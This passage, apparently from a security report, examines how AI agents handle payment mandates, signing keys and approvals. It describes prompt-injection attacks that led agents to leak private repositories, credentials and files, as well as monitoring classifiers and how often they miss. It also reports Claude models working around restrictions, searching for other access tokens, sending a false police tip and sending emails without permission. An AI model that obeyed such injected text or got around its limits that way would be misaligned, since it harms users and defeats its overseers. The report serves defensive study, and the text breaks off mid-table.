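Ana's original mandate is for one pair of a particular shoe from either Harbour or Northgate. On Tuesday night, Harbour cuts its price to $139 and Northgate to $145. The agent orders from both at the same time, either because injected text has misled it or because Harbour was slow to reply.

Each order has its own checkout, its own closed mandates and its own nonces. Neither is a copy of the other, so a verifier that looks only for repeated nonces would accept both. The $149.99 ceiling applies to each payment separately, and Ana pays $284 for two pairs. How soon anyone could notice depends on what each party sees:

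| Party | What it sees | Could it notice? | What AP2 requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour and Northgate | Their own order, and a hash in place of the other shop's name | No | Nothing |
| Payment processors | Payments to the shops they serve | Only if both shops use the same processor | May refuse |
| Credential provider | Both payments and the open mandate behind them | Yes, if it keeps a record | May refuse |
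| Card network | Both, if the credential provider passes the mandates on | Yes, if it keeps a record | May refuse |
| Ana's agent | Everything | Yes | Must not place the second order |

The agent is therefore responsible for preventing the second order, even though it is the one party that an attacker may be influencing. AP2's security rules even assign this duty to the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, meaning the language model. This may be a mistake, since the designers elsewhere suggest using ordinary code. But the company that runs the agent supplies that code, and the shops and payment companies cannot see whether it works.

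The credential provider is best placed to stop the second order, because Ana's mandate names one card and both requests go to the same provider. It could record the open mandate at the first request and refuse any other request under that mandate until the first had failed. Since both requests might arrive at once, it would have to check and update the record in a single step, as Lan and colleagues' verifier does with nonces.

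A strict single-use rule need not block honest retries, because AP2 lets the provider cancel the first payment token and issue another. If the first payment has gone through, the provider gets a receipt and knows to refuse. There seems to be little reason to leave this check optional, and *Beyond the Mandate* lists single use among the security requirements that verifiers should enforce.

Until the rule changes, Ana could add a total budget of $149.99, which would require someone to track the total spent. But the documentation describes this limit for repeat purchases, and some companies may not support it for a single purchase.

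Ana's exposure also grows with the number of shops she permits. If a mandate covers fifty shops and nobody counts orders across them, the agent could place as many as fifty orders, worth up to $7,499.50. Permitting cards from several providers increases her exposure too, because then no single provider sees every payment.

### Where limits work, and what live use would have to show

Limits work best on the amount and payee of a single payment, because the harm is mostly financial, the limit is also in money, and a company other than the merchant can enforce it. Even then, they work only if the user sets sensible limits and signs the ones she meant to sign.

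Other acts fit this pattern less well. The limits on the packaging contract would still allow clause 14. A maximum of fifty emails a day caps how many customers receive a false delivery date, but not how much the mistake harms each of them. A coding agent restricted to one folder can still add a security hole to a file in that folder.

For payments, the evidence so far comes from test systems and from attacks that researchers wrote themselves. A live deployment could settle much of the argument if a credential provider or card network published a few figures:

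- how many open mandates contain a ceiling, a payee list and an item list, and how far the ceilings exceed the prices paid
- how many payments each limit blocked, and how many of those turned out to be honest
- how many open mandates agents presented more than once, and how often a second payment went through
- how many purchases users returned or disputed, divided into those within and outside their limits, with the same users' ordinary purchases for comparison

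The last figure would be the most useful. If users rarely regret purchases within their limits, AP2's designers are right in practice, even if attacks succeed in a laboratory. Disputes alone would undercount the problem, though, because someone who pays $53 too much for a decent pair of shoes may never find out. The company would also have to sample purchases and check what else was on sale at the time.

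## Can a key be kept from being stolen or misused?

Ana's credential provider accepts a payment because it carries a signature from her agent's key. The signature is good evidence only if nobody else can use the key. A thief can copy the key and sign with it on his own computer until somebody revokes it. An attacker can also leave the key in place and trick the program that holds it into signing something for him. Engineers have good defences against copying but weaker ones against misuse, because a request from a misled agent looks like any other request from that agent.

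### How attackers steal credentials

Agents on developers' computers mostly use the credentials they find there. Some of these are signing keys, but most are tokens and API keys, which work for anyone who holds them.

In August 2025 attackers put malware into several versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The malware searched for GitHub tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys, which developers can use to log in to servers and sign commits. It then posted what it found to public GitHub repositories. According to GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025), 1,079 of these repositories contained 2,349 distinct secrets. The company's summary treats each repository as one compromised machine. About half the secrets still worked when GitGuardian checked. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901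 secrets.

The malware also prompted AI assistants on the infected machines to list files that might hold secrets. It tried this on 366 machines but got a list from only 95, and GitGuardian believes many assistants refused. The refusals helped little, because the malware could read the files itself.

A worm called Shai-Hulud spread in a similar way through npm, the largest registry of JavaScript packages. It had infected more than 500 packages by September 2025, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. A new version infected over 400 more in August 2026. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports that when a developer installed an infected package, this version searched her machine for credentials. If it found an npm token, it downloaded every package she could publish, added itself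 to each one and published the results.

The worm could use only tokens that allowed publishing without two-factor authentication, such as a code or a fingerprint from the owner. This is some of the best evidence that a stolen credential does less harm when a person has to take part in using it.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) examined data from an earlier wave of the worm and found 33,185 distinct secrets on 6,943 machines. About 59% of the machines were automated build servers, which often hold the credentials for publishing software.

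Agents add to the number of exposed keys. Many connect to other services through tool servers, small programs that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that not every service supports OAuth, so many tool servers require a long-term API key, which users often keep in a configuration file.

For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) and colleagues at the security company Astrix had a language model read the introductory files of 5,205 tool-server repositories. About 88% of the servers required credentials, and 53% relied on long-lived keys or tokens, but only 8.5% used OAuth. These figures are rough because, by Skverer's account, about 30% of the repositories weren't real tool servers and the model couldn't identify the type of credential in 26.4% of cases.

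GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets that developers had published by mistake on public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Configuration files for tool servers contained 24,008 secrets, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. A thief could have copied and used the valid ones without breaking into anything.

### Misuse without theft: the confused deputy

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that needed no stolen credential. The researchers gave an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, access to a test account with one public repository and several private ones. They then filed a bug report in the public repository, which anyone can do, and included instructions for the agent. When the user asked the agent to look at the open bug reports, it read the private repositories and published details from them, including the user's salary.

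The fault was that one token gave the agent access to every repository the user owned. GitHub's connector worked as intended. The attacker never saw the token, so storing it more safely would have made no difference.

The agent was a confused deputy, an older term that the National Cyber Security Centre adapted as "confusable deputy". The name comes from Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to its own directory because it kept a file of statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the company's billing records.

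Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler serving "two masters". It had authority from both the user and Tymshare, but no way to specify which it was using. He proposed using capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't have made the compiler write to it.

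Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends the same remedy for AI agents. The remedy would have helped in the GitHub case, because an agent with a capability for only the public repository couldn't have read the private ones. But it works less well for an agent that needs several capabilities at once. Hardy's compiler had separate pieces of code for statistics and debugging, and a programmer could give each the right capability. A language model reads its user's request and a stranger's bug report together, so it may use a capability the user gave it to do what the stranger asked.

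Anything that signs on request can become a confused deputy too. It has authority over the key, and somebody else chooses the message.

### Who can make each arrangement sign

Custody is the arrangement that decides where a key is and which programs can have it sign. Suppose that a developer wants her coding agent's commits to carry signatures. She could choose among six arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who can get a signature | Can malware on the agent's machine copy the key? |
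|---|---|---|
| Key file on disk | Any program that can read the file | Yes |
| ssh-agent | Any program that can connect to it, usually everything the developer runs | Not through ssh-agent, but perhaps from the original file |
| Hardware module or secure enclave | Any program the operating system lets through, sometimes only after a person presses a button | No |
| Signing service outside the sandbox | Anyone with a login the service accepts, for requests that pass its checks | No |
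| Key split among several parties | Enough of the parties acting together | Only one share |
| Smart-contract wallet with a session key | Whoever holds the session key, within the wallet's limits | The session key, but not the owner's key |

When the key is stored in a file, git starts a signing program that reads the key and calculates the signature. The agent normally runs under the developer's account, so it can also read the file, as can any malware it installs. A passphrase on the key helps only if the agent can't obtain the passphrase.

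The program ssh-agent, which is unrelated to AI, loads the key into memory when the developer unlocks it. Git sends it the data to sign, and it returns a signature but never the key. By default it doesn't check what a signature is for. The developer can have it request confirmation each time, but the usual prompt shows only which key would be used, not the commit to be signed.

Many laptops have a hardware module, such as a TPM or Apple's Secure Enclave, that creates the key inside a chip and never releases it. Ordinary malware can't copy the key, but software still chooses what to sign, as with Ellison and Schneier's tamper-resistant card. A device with a button limits the number of signatures. If the device has no screen, though, malware can wait until the developer expects to sign a commit and send it a different one.

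### Keeping keys outside the agent's sandbox

Companies that run coding agents can put the key on another machine entirely. The agent then works in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and websites it can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the company does this for the web version of its coding agent, Claude Code. Login credentials and signing keys stay outside the sandbox. When the agent wants to send its changes to GitHub:

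1. The git program in the sandbox contacts a proxy, using a credential made for that purpose.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, for example that the changes are going to the branch the user chose.
3. The proxy adds the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

An agent misled by hidden text can still send harmful code to the permitted branch, but it can't take the token or use it on another branch.

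Anthropic doesn't rely on the model to protect credentials, and a test described in *How we contain Claude across products* shows why. In February 2026 a researcher persuaded a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among routine steps, the prompt included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic points out that the model had little basis for treating the instruction as suspicious, since it came from the user. Only a barrier around the file or the network would have stopped the credentials from being sent.

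Some research designs don't even give the agent a signature. Zhou and Zhang describe one in which a custodian holds the credentials and the user approves a standardised description of an operation. The custodian checks that the request matches the description and then carries out the operation itself.

A signing service must also stay out of reach of the code it signs for. In May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, all with valid signatures. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how. (SLSA is a set of security levels for systems that build software.) An outsider's proposed change ran on TanStack's build system and left malicious code in a shared cache. The next release run loaded that code, which found a short-lived token proving the run's identity in the machine's memory. The attackers used the token to get signatures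 from the normal signing service.

The signatures named the correct project and build process. There was no long-term key to steal, but the attackers used the short-lived token within the same run, before it expired. SLSA's third level would have blocked this route, because it requires that builds can't alter one another's caches and that no build step can reach the signing credentials. But it doesn't require the source code to be harmless. In the August wave of Shai-Hulud, an attacker took over a maintainer's account and added malicious code to the project itself. The project's own release system then built and published the infected packages, according to Zscaler's *Tracking Shai-Hulud* (2026). Even perfect isolation of the signing key wouldn't have prevented that.

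### Splitting the key

A developer who doesn't want any single machine to hold the key can split it. In the Schnorr family of signature schemes, which includes EdDSA, a signature contains a number of the form

s = r + e·sk

where *r* is a fresh secret number and *e* is a hash that depends on the message. Suppose that sk = k₁ + k₂, with *k₁* on the agent's machine and *k₂* on a server that checks the agent's requests. Each calculates its own part:

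s₁ = r₁ + e·k₁ and s₂ = r₂ + e·k₂

The sum *s₁ + s₂* is a valid signature under *sk*, although neither machine ever had the whole key. The arithmetic is modulo a large prime, and real protocols add steps to stop either side from cheating. More elaborate versions let any two of three parties sign, so a share on the developer's phone can replace one that is lost.

If a key is split between an agent and a server, a thief has to break into both to steal it. Whether the split also prevents misuse depends on which requests the server approves. If it adds its part to every request, a misled agent gets a signature as easily as it would with a whole key. The verifier can't tell that the key was split, because the result looks like an ordinary signature from one key.

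### Wallets that limit what a key can spend

With a smart-contract wallet, such as the one in Ghosh's design, the limits apply even to a thief, because the wallet itself decides which signatures to accept. The owner keeps her main key elsewhere, perhaps on a hardware device, and uses it to register a second key for the agent, called a session key. For each payment of *v* to a recipient *p* at time *t*, the wallet can check that the session key signed it and that

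v ≤ m, S + v ≤ B, t < T and p ∈ R

Here *m* is the maximum payment, *S* the amount already spent, *B* the total budget, *T* the expiry and *R* the set of permitted recipients. Suppose the owner allows $20 per payment and $200 in total for a week. If a thief copies the session key after the agent has spent $60, the thief can spend at most $140, and only with recipients on the owner's list.

The wallet also keeps the running total itself and processes payments one at a time, so two simultaneous orders can't both spend the last $20. AP2 makes the equivalent check optional.

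Not all agent wallets have this protection. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which the model may control a wallet's private keys directly. An attacker who misleads such an agent could empty the wallet. The paper also describes the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo. In its mode for services that charge by use, the agent puts money in escrow and signs vouchers against it as it goes, so the most it can lose in that session is the money in escrow.

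### The Agent Authenticator

Session keys work because the wallet can enforce limits, but most services that agents use, such as GitHub or an email provider, receive only a token. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes something closer to a passkey for agents. A passkey is a separate key pair for each website, usually stored in secure hardware, and the browser lets each key work only on its own site. But a person has to approve every use of a passkey, so an agent can't use one alone.

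The design divides the work among three programs on the agent's side. The agent, including every program it starts, counts as untrusted. The runtime launches the agent and controls its network connections. The authenticator runs separately from both, holds the keys in secure hardware and does the signing. To give an agent access to a code host, for example:

1. The authenticator creates a key pair for this agent at this code host only, along with evidence of how well the hardware protects it.
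2. It shows the developer a draft mandate in plain language. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time.
3. She signs the mandate with her own passkey.
4. The code host checks the evidence and the mandate, and links the new public key to her account.

When the agent later wants to act, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a record *d*. In simplified form:

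d = service ‖ challenge ‖ H(mandate) ‖ level ‖ counter ‖ action ‖ mb ‖ ha

The challenge is a nonce that the code host chooses. The counter must rise each time. If it doesn't, the host revokes the key, because someone may have cloned it. If all the checks succeed, the host issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

The model can request an action, but it can't choose which service the signature is for. The runtime fills that in from the live encrypted connection. If injected text sends the agent to a fake copy of the code host, the authenticator has no key for that address and signs nothing.

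The last two fields are flags, *mb* and *ha*. The first means that the agent is acting within its mandate, and the second means that a human approved this specific action. When *ha* is set, the developer's passkey must also have signed *H(d)*, so the agent can't invent her approval or reuse it for another action. A verifier can therefore distinguish an action she approved herself from one that merely fell within her limits. She can approve on her phone even if the agent runs in the cloud.

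The *level* field describes how well the agent's side protects the key:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Ordinary software |
| AL1 | The operating system's key store without separate hardware, or only a cloud provider's identity for the program |
| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, but other software on the machine isn't isolated |
| AL3 | Secure hardware that also isolates the agent's code and checks the runtime |

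A package registry could require AL2 and human approval for publishing, without having to know every manufacturer's hardware. A high level shows the key is hard to copy, but an agent at AL3 can be misled as easily as one at AL0.

The authenticator also logs each request it signs or refuses. Like Mandato's proxy, it chains the entries by their hashes, and it sends the service the latest hash with each signature. When someone withdraws the agent's access at the company's login provider, the authenticator destroys the keys.

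### How much it would have prevented

Nobody has built the Agent Authenticator yet. Ganesan reports no measurements and describes the security analysis as informal. Using published accounts of five incidents, Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three, including the Nx theft and Shai-Hulud, and contained the other two, including the GitHub connector case.

The judgement about Nx is plausible for any service that accepts the new keys, since malware can't copy them out of the hardware. Malware could still steal other secrets on the machine, such as cryptocurrency wallet files. For Shai-Hulud, the design would require a person to approve each publication, which should stop a worm that depends on tokens without a second factor. It might not stop a poisoned release from the project's own build system, because the maintainer could approve it without noticing the malicious code.

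In the GitHub connector case, the fixed destination would have made no difference, because the private repositories and the public one were all on GitHub. Only a mandate restricted to the right repositories would have helped, and the developer would have had to write it.

In an attack on Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own API key. The agent used that key to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The destination was on the approved list, and nobody had stolen or misused any of the user's credentials. Ganesan's authenticator controls only the keys it holds, so it might not detect the use of a key that the attacker supplied. Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that rejects any request to its service that lacks the session's own token.

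Ganesan also excludes attackers with administrator rights on a developer's machine. Even against ordinary malware, the authenticator has to identify which program is requesting a signature. Most desktop operating systems can't prove that, so the authenticator relies on a software check that it launched the program itself. Partly for this reason, Ganesan would require human approval for risky actions, but warns that people may tire of the prompts.

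### What custody leaves to limits and approvals

With good custody, an attacker can use a key only through the agent or its machine, and only while he still has influence there. How much this protects the user depends on what the key can do. If a thief copies Ana's agent key along with her mandates, he can make only the purchases they permit, and only until Wednesday. Storing the key in hardware would be sensible, but these limits already prevent most of the harm. The developer's personal signing key has no such limits. A thief could use it to sign any change to any project in her name, so the agent shouldn't be able to use that key without her.

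The purchasing manager's key needs similar care, because it can bind her employer to any contract. She could keep it in certified hardware and give her agent a separate key that works only with a signed mandate. The hardware would protect her key from thieves, but the agent could still accept clause 14 with its own key, so she would have to address that risk through the limits she sets or by requiring her approval.

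A key can be stored safely and still be misused. In company email, the DKIM key stays on the mail server, and the sales manager's agent never handles it. But the server signs whatever the agent sends from her mailbox, including a promise to deliver on 12 March, a date the factory can't meet.

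## When should an agent sign, ask or refuse, and do people catch what it passes to them?

Unlike a mail server with a DKIM key, the sales manager's agent can question a delivery date before it signs the message. It can ask her whether 12 March is right, or decline to send the email. How much this helps depends on which requests the agent passes to her and how many of the bad ones she rejects.

### A rule for each signing request

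An agent can decide what to do with a request by applying these tests in order:

1. Refuse if the user, the recipient or the law forbids the act, if the signature would deceive the recipient, or if nobody can inspect what the signature would cover.
2. Sign if the act is within scope, the agent can read everything the signature will cover, the request traces to the principal, and the effect is small or reversible.
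3. Ask the user about everything else.

The refusals come first because the user's approval wouldn't fix the problem. If a contract incorporates terms from a web page that won't open, the purchasing manager can approve it, but she still won't know what she has agreed to.

Ordinary code should test whether a payment is within scope, as AP2 requires. Deciding whether an email would deceive a customer takes judgement, so a language model has to do it and will sometimes be wrong. To limit the harm, the program that holds the key can let the model stop a signature but never override a failed check.

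Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy for agents that handle money, ranging from agents that only give advice to agents whose individual transactions nobody oversees. An agent that follows this rule is at the second level, where it carries out approved kinds of transaction by itself and people decide the exceptions.

The rule gives these results for the four running examples:

| | Sign | Ask | Refuse |
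|---|---|---|---|
| Email | A delivery date that the factory's schedule confirms | A date the agent has worked out from old emails | A claim that the manager has checked with the factory, when she hasn't |
| Contract | An order for a few hundred sample boxes | A year of deliveries | A contract with terms that nobody can open |
| Commit | A bug fix on a separate branch, with the agent's own key | A release to the public | A kernel sign-off in the developer's name |
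| Purchase | The exact shoe Ana named, for $139 | A $148 pair, because the shop's page suggests that the $95 pair has sold out | A second pair from another shop |

For contracts, this is stricter than the second view. A year of deliveries at €0.42 a box and 25,000 boxes a month costs €126,000. That is neither small nor reversible, so the agent has to ask even if every term is within the manager's limits.

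Nobody can take back an email, so a cautious agent would ask the sales manager before making each promise. The manager can avoid this by deciding in advance that the agent may promise any date the factory's schedule confirms.

The agent should ask Ana before buying the $148 pair of shoes, even though the purchase is within all her limits, because its reason for choosing the more expensive pair came from the shop that profits from the choice.

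### What a good question contains

If the agent asks only "Approve $148 to Harbour Shoes?", Ana has nothing to disagree with. A better question would be, "The $95 pair appears to be sold out on Harbour's page, but I couldn't confirm it. Should I buy the $148 pair, or wait? You can return it within 30 days. If you don't answer, I won't buy anything."

This tells her why the agent is asking, where the doubtful information came from, whether she can undo the purchase and what happens if she ignores the message. It also gives her a real alternative. The trusted surface should still show the item, the amount and the payee separately from the agent's wording.

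When an agent asks for permission, it also has to name the specific action it wants to take. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a developer tells her agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent tries a force-push, a command that overwrites a project's recorded history. She asked for a cleanup but never mentioned overwriting anything. The agent should ask "May I overwrite the history of this branch?", because she would say yes to "May I finish the cleanup?" without having agreed to the overwrite.

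Some evidence suggests that people engage more with questions that leave room for disagreement. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to run a command. The two kinds of rejection aren't equivalent, since someone may reject a plan merely to improve it.

### What developers tell their agents to do

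In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its models, which it wants to guide their development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, is open for public consultation. It ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

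Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands. Since August 2026, most new sessions on individual and team plans start in "auto mode" instead. In this mode, Claude Code reads files and edits the project's own files without review. A second model, the classifier, checks riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the pages and files it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hidden text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. The classifier treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user authorises it. It can never approve one category of actions, which includes sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants such an action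 has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

After a block, the agent is supposed to look for a safer way to do the job without working around the restriction. If it can't make progress, it turns to the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Anthropic's software returns to asking for approval. If no one is available to ask, the program stops.

Microsoft and Anthropic both want agents to respect restrictions. When an agent runs into one, the task fails under Microsoft's draft, while Anthropic's agent keeps going if it can. Anthropic's approach is more useful to someone who leaves an agent working overnight, but it depends on the agent distinguishing a safer route from a workaround, which Claude has not always done.

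### What agents do when something is in the way

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In other cases Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

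Most of these cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. When Claude couldn't finish a task within its restrictions, it went around them instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks that stating the target and the permitted actions more clearly might have prevented some of the failures, but adds that real users give vague tasks every day. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

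Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). An agent following the rule above would have refused, because the tip deceived its recipient. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier sent emails without permission.

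Persistence is especially worrying in an agent that signs things. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and, without asking, searched the machine's settings and configuration files for other access tokens. An agent whose mandate had expired might similarly search for the developer's personal key, which is another reason to keep that key out of its reach.

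It is hard to tell how common this is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, in ways that affected real people and organisations. But the task was a hacking challenge with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, conditions that make such behaviour more likely. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for a related model, Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around restrictions in under 0.01% of its responses, but that figure depends on what Anthropic's monitoring detected.

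Ghosh watched agents that could actually propose transactions. Two Claude models, Opus and the smaller Haiku, each did ten tasks with a test wallet, and six of the ten contained an injected instruction:

| Injected instruction | Opus | Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a fake invoice | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Trade on a fake exchange | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Pay an extra fee | Made the trade without the fee | Declined the whole task |
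| Claim free tokens from a program that drains wallets | Declined | Tried to comply |
| Hand over ownership of the vault | Declined | Tried to comply |
| Deposit money in a fake bridge | Proposed the deposit | Proposed the deposit |

The models went along with four of the twelve instructions. A safety filter in the agent software blocked Haiku's two attempts, and the signing guard refused both deposits. The agents knew they were in a test, which may have made them more careful. Ghosh reports no case in which an agent asked its user a question, although it would have been sensible to ask about an unfamiliar bridge (a service that moves assets from one blockchain to another). When Haiku declined an honest trade because of a suspicious fee, the user lost the trade.

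### Does the request come from the user?

Some programs automatically check whether a request traces to the principal. One of them, Progent, has a language model list the actions that the user's message permits, and blocks all others.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that this can fail in long sessions. A language model can take in only so much text, so when a conversation gets too long, the agent's software replaces the earlier part with a summary written by a model, a step called compaction. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex insert this summary as a message from the user, as they did in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded. Anything the summary repeats from emails or web pages then looks like the user's own words.

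In their example, a user asks a banking agent how much she spent in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because a question about spending doesn't authorise a payment. Later, the software compacts the conversation into a summary that lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent treats this as a request from the user and permits only the transfer to the attacker.

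In 30 banking trials, Progent's new list of permissions included the attacker's account 16 times when the summary was in the user's position, and never when the same kind of summary appeared as tool output. In a larger test, 31 of 100 attacks succeeded after compaction with Progent running, compared with 33 without it, so the defence had practically stopped working.

Those tests used an older, small model, gpt-4o-mini. Newer models usually mark injected commands as suspicious when they write a summary, but they rarely recognise false data. Fei and colleagues had a user state whom to pay, planted a notice with a different account number, and later had the user ask to pay the rent. Permissions that one model wrote from the summary allowed payment to the planted account in 91% of cases, and those written by another model did so in 59%. Permissions based on the user's own words never allowed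 payment to that account.

They also prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Let *p_L* be the probability that a system accepts an account number from a genuine document, and *p_A* the probability that it accepts one from a forgery. If the system has only the text to go on, then

p_L − p_A ≤ d

where *d*, between 0 and 1, measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart. A perfect imitation makes *d* zero, and the system must then accept forgeries exactly as often as genuine documents.

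Fei and colleagues' solution is to let the agent read the summary but give Progent only what the user really wrote. The software attaches a code to each of her messages when it arrives:

w = MAC(K, session ‖ i ‖ origin ‖ text)

where *K* is a secret key that the agent's tools can't read and *i* is the message's number. Before Progent decides anything, a program checks every code and makes sure that the list of messages is complete and in order. An attacker therefore can't insert a message, repeat an old one or leave out a cancellation. If any check fails, Progent permits nothing. No attacker's action succeeded in the 40 attacked sessions that the researchers reran with this defence.

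If the user leaves a detail to a document, a good forgery could fool the agent. For example, when the purchasing manager tells her agent to pay the packaging company's latest invoice, the agent takes the account number from the invoice. Unless something authenticates the sender, the agent should ask her before signing, and point out that the account differs from the one the manufacturer paid last time.

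### Can a second model do the checking?

If a person isn't available, another model could review each request. Ghosh tried this with Claude Opus 5.5 on 120 of the Proof-Gated Signing scenarios, half of them harmful. Ghosh gave the reviewer the user's task and the decoded transaction and, in a second round, added a simulation of the transaction's effects.

It prevented 58.3% of the attacks both times, compared with 93.3% for Proof-Gated Signing on the same scenarios. The simulation did change which attacks it caught:

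| | Without the simulation | With the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fake exchange that pays out far less than it quotes | 1 of 5 caught | 5 of 5 caught |
| Exchange whose owner replaces its program after the check | 3 of 5 caught | 0 of 5 caught |
| Trade that others can exploit by moving the price | 5 of 5 caught | 4 of 5 caught |
| Fake bridge | 0 of 5 caught | 0 of 5 caught |
| All harmless scenarios | 85% passed | 98% passed |

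In the second row, the simulation ran before the owner replaced the program, so its result looked clean. The reviewer approved the attack, though it had caught the same attack more often when it had less information. Five scenarios of each kind are too few for precise rates, but the mechanism is clear enough. People who see a preview of a transaction could make the same mistake.

Without the simulation, the reviewer noticed every large trade for which the agent had set no minimum price, which is risky even if nobody has exploited it yet. It also rejected all five harmless trades that lacked a minimum price.

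Anthropic's classifier did better on actions that coding agents had actually attempted. In a test Anthropic describes, it missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. When it missed a case, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user, based on what the company calls "approval-shaped evidence", such as consent to a similar action earlier.

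### How often people notice

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command, up from the 93% Anthropic gave in its earlier article. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a careful person would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

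The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. From the published counts, one can work out how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding all the testers to the classifier would therefore have stopped only six more commands.

The testers were not protecting their own code, and a developer might pay more attention to a command that could delete her work. Anthropic also published the study to justify a change to its product. But its data on real users suggest that many are tired of the prompts. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them off.

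Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task.

### Bybit: when the screen is wrong

Even careful reviewers can still approve a bad transaction if the screen shows them a different one. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

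Bybit's staff were moving money out of a wallet that required approval from several people. They used a website run by Safe, the company that made the wallet software. Attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and changed the website's code so that it behaved differently for Bybit. The signers saw a routine transfer on their screens, but the transaction they signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the attackers had written. The attackers then emptied the wallet.

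The signers also had hardware wallets meant to protect them, but the devices didn't show the transaction in a form that made the substitution obvious. The signers therefore relied largely on the website, and all their signatures were valid.

Requiring several signers helps only if they can make independent judgements. Suppose each person catches a share *h* of bad requests. If *n* people judge independently, together they catch

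1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If each person has a 13.6% chance (*h*) of catching a bad transaction, three people checking independently would catch 35.5% of them. If all three rely on the same screen and it shows false details, the second and third add almost nothing. At least one signer should decode the transaction on a separate device, using software from a different supplier. If none of the signers can read what they are signing, they should refuse. At Bybit, refusing would have delayed a transfer.

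### What gets through

If agents flag a share *a* of bad requests, and people reject a share *h* of those, the share that gets through is

1 − ah

The measurements above give a rough idea of the result. They come from different tests with different kinds of bad request, and the last row is an assumption:

| Arrangement | *a* | *h* | Bad requests that get through |
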